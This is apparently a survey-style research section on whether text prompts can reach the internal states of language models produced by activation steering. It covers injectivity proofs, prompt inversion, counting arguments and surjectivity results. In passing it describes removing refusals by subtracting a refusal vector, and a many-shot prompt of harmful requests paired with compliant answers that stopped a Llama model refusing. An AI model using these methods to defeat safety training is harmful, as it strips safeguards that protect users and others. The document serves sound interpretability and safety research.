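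## Which complete internal states prompts can produce

The whole-state claim requires a prompt to set thousands of coordinates at once. For language models, it is false if the prompt must produce a given state exactly, but the proof depends mainly on prompts being countable. Whether prompts can come close to an arbitrary state is still open.

### Activation steering

In activation steering, the researcher adds the same vector $v$ at every token position of a chosen layer. If $r_i$ is the ordinary state at position $i$ of a fixed text, the steered state is

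$$\tilde r_i = r_i + \lambda v,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. To find $v$, researchers commonly run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract the average state of one set from that of the other. In many chat models, subtracting such a vector for refusal is enough to make the model answer requests it normally declines.

Mishra and colleagues argue that users who can only type may be unable to produce the internal states that steering produces. They therefore object to the common inference that a model's safety training is brittle if the model is easy to steer.

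### Different prompts, different states

Their argument builds on a theorem by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. The theorem is that different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last token, a property called injectivity. "Almost surely" means that exceptions can exist but have probability zero.

The proof treats the model's weights as the variable. For two different prompts, let $h(\Theta)$ be the squared distance between their last-token states when the weights are $\Theta$. If every operation in the network is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near any point, then $h$ is real-analytic too. GELU and SiLU meet this condition, but ReLU doesn't. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The function $h$ isn't zero everywhere, because some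 weights separate the two prompts, for instance weights that make one head copy the first token at which the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same last-token state. This remains true after a finite number of training steps, because gradient descent almost surely can't move the weights onto a set with no volume.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

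Their algorithm SipIt uses injectivity to recover a prompt from its states at one layer. It tries vocabulary tokens in the first position until one reproduces the first state, keeps that token, and does the same for each later position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are invertible only when the inputs are tokens, not when they are arbitrary vectors.

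Repeated tokens appear to be an exception to the claim that different prompts produce different states. In models like Llama, all copies of a repeated token have the same state if nothing else comes before them, so "the" and "the the" end in identical states. The proof outline uses position vectors to separate prompts of different lengths, but these models don't have them. This exception does little to weaken the argument about steering, since collisions between prompts only reduce the number of reachable states.

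### Why steered states match no prompt

Mishra and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the distance between a steered state and the ordinary state produced by another prompt. They make the same assumptions about smooth operations, random initial weights and finite training, and consider three kinds of steering vector.

The simplest case is a random steering vector $v$. Prompts produce only finitely many states, and adding $\lambda v$ to one of them at the first position gives another only if $\lambda v$ equals the difference between the two, which has probability zero for a random $v$.

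A difference of averages has to be treated separately because it depends on the same weights as the states. If each set contained a single prompt, $v$ would be the difference between two reachable states, and adding it to one would give the other exactly. The theorem therefore requires at least two prompts in each set. It also assumes that no position has the same token in every prompt of a set. Chat programs usually wrap every prompt in the same markers, so this condition often fails as stated, although the conclusion probably still holds.

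Finally, someone could choose $v$ to make the steered states match the other prompt's states at one position, but the two would then almost surely differ at the next position.

### Two searches for a matching prompt

The experiments used three small chat models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. The researchers steered each with a refusal vector and with a vector for an "evil" persona, on ten prompts per vector.

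They first ran SipIt on the states. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary states, and the distance to the correct token's state was close to zero. On steered states, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When they chose the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, which produced unsteered behaviour.

The failure at the first token is weak evidence, because each vocabulary token gives only one state in that position. The return to the original prompt also has a simple geometric explanation. Suppose that another token's state is a distance $D$ from the original one, and that the steering vector makes an angle $\varphi$ with the line between them. The steered state is closer to the other token only if

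$$\lambda\|v\|\cos\varphi > D/2.$$

With $D = 10$ and $\cos\varphi = 0.1$, the added vector must be longer than 50. If it is perpendicular to the line, no length is enough. So the original prompt can remain the nearest match even under strong steering if the vector doesn't point towards any other token's state.

SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original. The second experiment relaxed this assumption by putting up to 64 example exchanges before the request, each with a harmful request and a compliant answer. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its states moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. The distance didn't shrink in the other two models either.

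A prompt and a steering vector can thus produce similar behaviour through different states. However, the distance to the steered state can grow even when the examples move the state in the steering direction. If the steering vector has length 5, and the examples move the state 3 units along it and 12 units perpendicular to it, the distance rises from 5 to about 12.2. The projection onto $v$ would have shown whether the examples moved the state in the steering direction.

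In a smaller test, the researchers told the Llama model to copy the steered answer from the prompt. It did so word for word, but its internal states while writing the answer didn't match the states produced by steering.

### Exact and approximate matches

The theorem rules out only exact equality between prompted and steered states, and Mishra and colleagues leave closeness for later work. Closeness is what matters for behaviour, because a transformer's output depends continuously on its states. A prompt that produced states close enough to the steered ones would give nearly the same next-token probabilities.

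With 256 levels per colour value, there are finitely many images, so they also produce finitely many internal states in a vision network. If the network's state were changed at random, almost surely no image would produce exactly the resulting state. The theorem therefore doesn't show a difference between text and vision.

The theorem also doesn't cover rounding. In a model with 4,096 coordinates stored as 16-bit numbers, one position can hold at most about $10^{19{,}728}$ different states. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that at a length of about 4,400 tokens, so some of them must share the same stored state. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models whose weights they had rounded to 4 or 8 bits, but they could test only a tiny sample of prompts. Mishra and colleagues got similar results from a 4-bit model and the original, but acknowledge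 that their theorem doesn't apply to the 4-bit model.

### Counting prompts and states

A rough count shows whether there are enough prompts to come close to every state. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and states with 4,096 coordinates. Divide the range of each coordinate into ten equal parts, which splits the space into $10^{4{,}096}$ cells. Covering the space at this precision requires at least one prompt per cell. The number of prompts with $n$ tokens is

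$$32{,}000^n \approx 10^{4.505\,n},$$

which reaches $10^{4{,}096}$ at about 909 tokens. A precision of 1% requires $10^{8{,}192}$ prompts, or about 1,820 tokens. Many models accept prompts far longer than that.

Short prompts fail this test by a huge margin. There are only about $10^{54}$ prompts of 12 tokens, so nearly all the cells must be empty whatever the architecture does. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values and therefore

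$$256^{150{,}528} \approx 10^{362{,}500}$$

versions. A text prompt would need about 80,500 tokens to have as many.

Having enough inputs is necessary for coverage but doesn't guarantee it. If training kept the last token's state near a 100-dimensional surface, longer prompts would only crowd more points near that surface. Many changes to a long prompt also barely affect the last state, because attention dilutes them. Injectivity guarantees that different prompts produce different states, but not how far apart those states are. With 2,000-token prompts, there are more prompts than cells even at 1% precision, so some prompts must produce states that are extremely close together.

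The count changes if the prompt has to produce the right state at every position. Reproducing a steered run in full requires this, because later tokens attend to all earlier positions. At 10% precision, each extra token multiplies the number of prompts by 32,000 but the number of cells by $10^{4{,}096}$, so text of any length can't cover the combined states.

Images don't have this shortage. For an image of this size, ViT-B/16 has 196 patch tokens, leaving aside the class token. Each has 768 coordinates, which gives 150,528 per layer, the same as the number of colour values in the image. The space of combined states therefore has $10^{150{,}528}$ cells, far fewer than the number of possible images. This doesn't show that images reach every cell, and most cells may well be unreachable, but it is a difference between prompts and images that the theorem about exact equality doesn't capture.

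### Free input vectors can reach every state

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that the whole-state claim would hold for the residual stream of a pre-norm transformer if the inputs could be any vectors instead of real tokens. The proof relies on normalisation.

Write the output of a pre-norm block as $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where LN is LayerNorm. Normalisation limits the length of the update $f$, say to $M$. To reach a target state $y$, we need an $x$ with

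$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

The right-hand side has length at most $\|y\| + M$, so it maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a ball into itself maps some point to itself, and that point is the required input.

In one dimension, suppose that a block adds a number between $-3$ and 3 to its input, and that the target output is 10. An input of 7 gives at most 10 and an input of 13 gives at least 10, so by continuity some input from 7 to 13 gives exactly 10.

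The proof also covers whole sequences, stacks of blocks, and RMSNorm. By contrast, two-layer networks with ReLU or GELU, and softmax attention without the additive stream, can leave sizeable regions unreachable for a substantial share of possible weights. The pre-norm design makes more states reachable because the stream carries the input forward and each update is bounded.

Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors that made GPT-2's last layer decode to a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after its training. They stress that the theorem assumes direct control of the embeddings, so it doesn't apply directly to prompts. The required vectors may be much longer than any real token's embedding, and the proof gives no efficient way to find them.

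The theorem requires a free vector at every position, so it doesn't cover a mixture of free vectors and real tokens. Mishra and colleagues put up to 15 freely optimised vectors in front of an ordinary prompt and couldn't reproduce the steered answers. This failure doesn't contradict the theorem, which also doesn't guarantee that a search will succeed.

### Controlling the text instead of the activations

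In engineering, a system is *controllable* if it can be driven into any chosen state. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) argue in *Taming AI Bots* that a well-trained chatbot is controllable, but they define its state as the window of recent tokens. Their argument therefore doesn't settle whether prompts can produce every possible set of activations.

In Soatto and colleagues' model, the user and the bot add tokens in turn. The user can control the last $\ell$ tokens only if the earlier part of the window can make the bot produce any next token, whatever the last $\ell - 2$ tokens are. A sufficient condition is that, with everything else fixed, each choice of one particular earlier token leads to a different next token, and every token in the vocabulary can be produced this way. The researchers partly postulate that well-trained models have properties of this kind, so the conclusion depends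 on that assumption.

Even complete control over the context window would let a user produce only the internal states that some text can produce, which would not include a steered state. The result is more relevant to behaviour than to internal states, because a user who wants a particular answer doesn't need a particular internal state.

### States that differ only in length

Any test of approximate reachability needs a suitable measure of distance. Mishra and colleagues use the ordinary distance between raw states, which includes differences in length that don't affect what the next block computes.

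Suppose an ordinary state has length 10 and steering adds a perpendicular vector of length 30, so the steered state has length 31.6. If some prompt produced a state in the same direction as the steered state but with length 10, the raw distance between the two would be 21.6, which looks like a clear mismatch. After RMSNorm they would be practically identical, but the match might not last, because the next block's update would change the shorter state's direction more.

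Ignoring the length of a state makes it only slightly easier for prompts to cover the space of states, since this removes just one of the 4,096 dimensions. Length matters more for steering, because a strong steering vector can lengthen the state considerably. Comparing normalised states would remove this difference in length.

### Does steering recreate a natural state?

Even if no prompt matches a steered state, steering might approximate a state that the model uses when it performs the task normally. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this in a Qwen model that put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model that translated English into Spanish.

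Each prompt contained ten worked examples and a question. In a shuffled version, the researchers reassigned the answers among the examples, so that "dog" might be paired with the Spanish for "cat". They tried to restore the correct answer by changing the state at the last token. As a reference, they replaced that state with the one from the unshuffled prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer, which gave the right answer on all 64 test prompts in each model. The table shows how much each change at a single layer increased the model's preference for the right answer, as a share of the increase from the reference.

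| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Add the full steering vector | 54% | 82% |
| Add the steering vector, shrunk to the natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Insert the state from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |

In Qwen, the full steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical distance between the states produced by the shuffled and correct prompts. In Llama, they were 26 times as long. Steering evidently didn't work by recreating the state that the correct prompt produces at that layer.

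The direction of the vector mattered more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, other vectors of the same length achieved at most 9% of the reference gain. In Qwen, three other vectors built from the model's own states achieved 61 to 67%, more than the intended vector did, while a random vector achieved 18%.

These results don't show that the steered states are unreachable, because Shih and colleagues compared each one with only one natural prompt. They also chose a single task and layer per model, and picked settings where steering worked well. The inserted state may have failed because the later layers could still read the shuffled examples at all the other positions.

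An internal edit can work without such a large push. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves in a simple puzzle and write down the puzzle's state after each one. They then edited the internal state of one written symbol to encode a different puzzle state, without changing the visible text. The model applied the next move to the edited puzzle state 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind.

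Inserting an internal state from a real occurrence of the other puzzle state worked about as well. A prompt had produced that internal state, so it was reachable, but the internal states around it now came from a different text. Each internal state can therefore be reachable at its own position even if no single prompt produces the whole combination.
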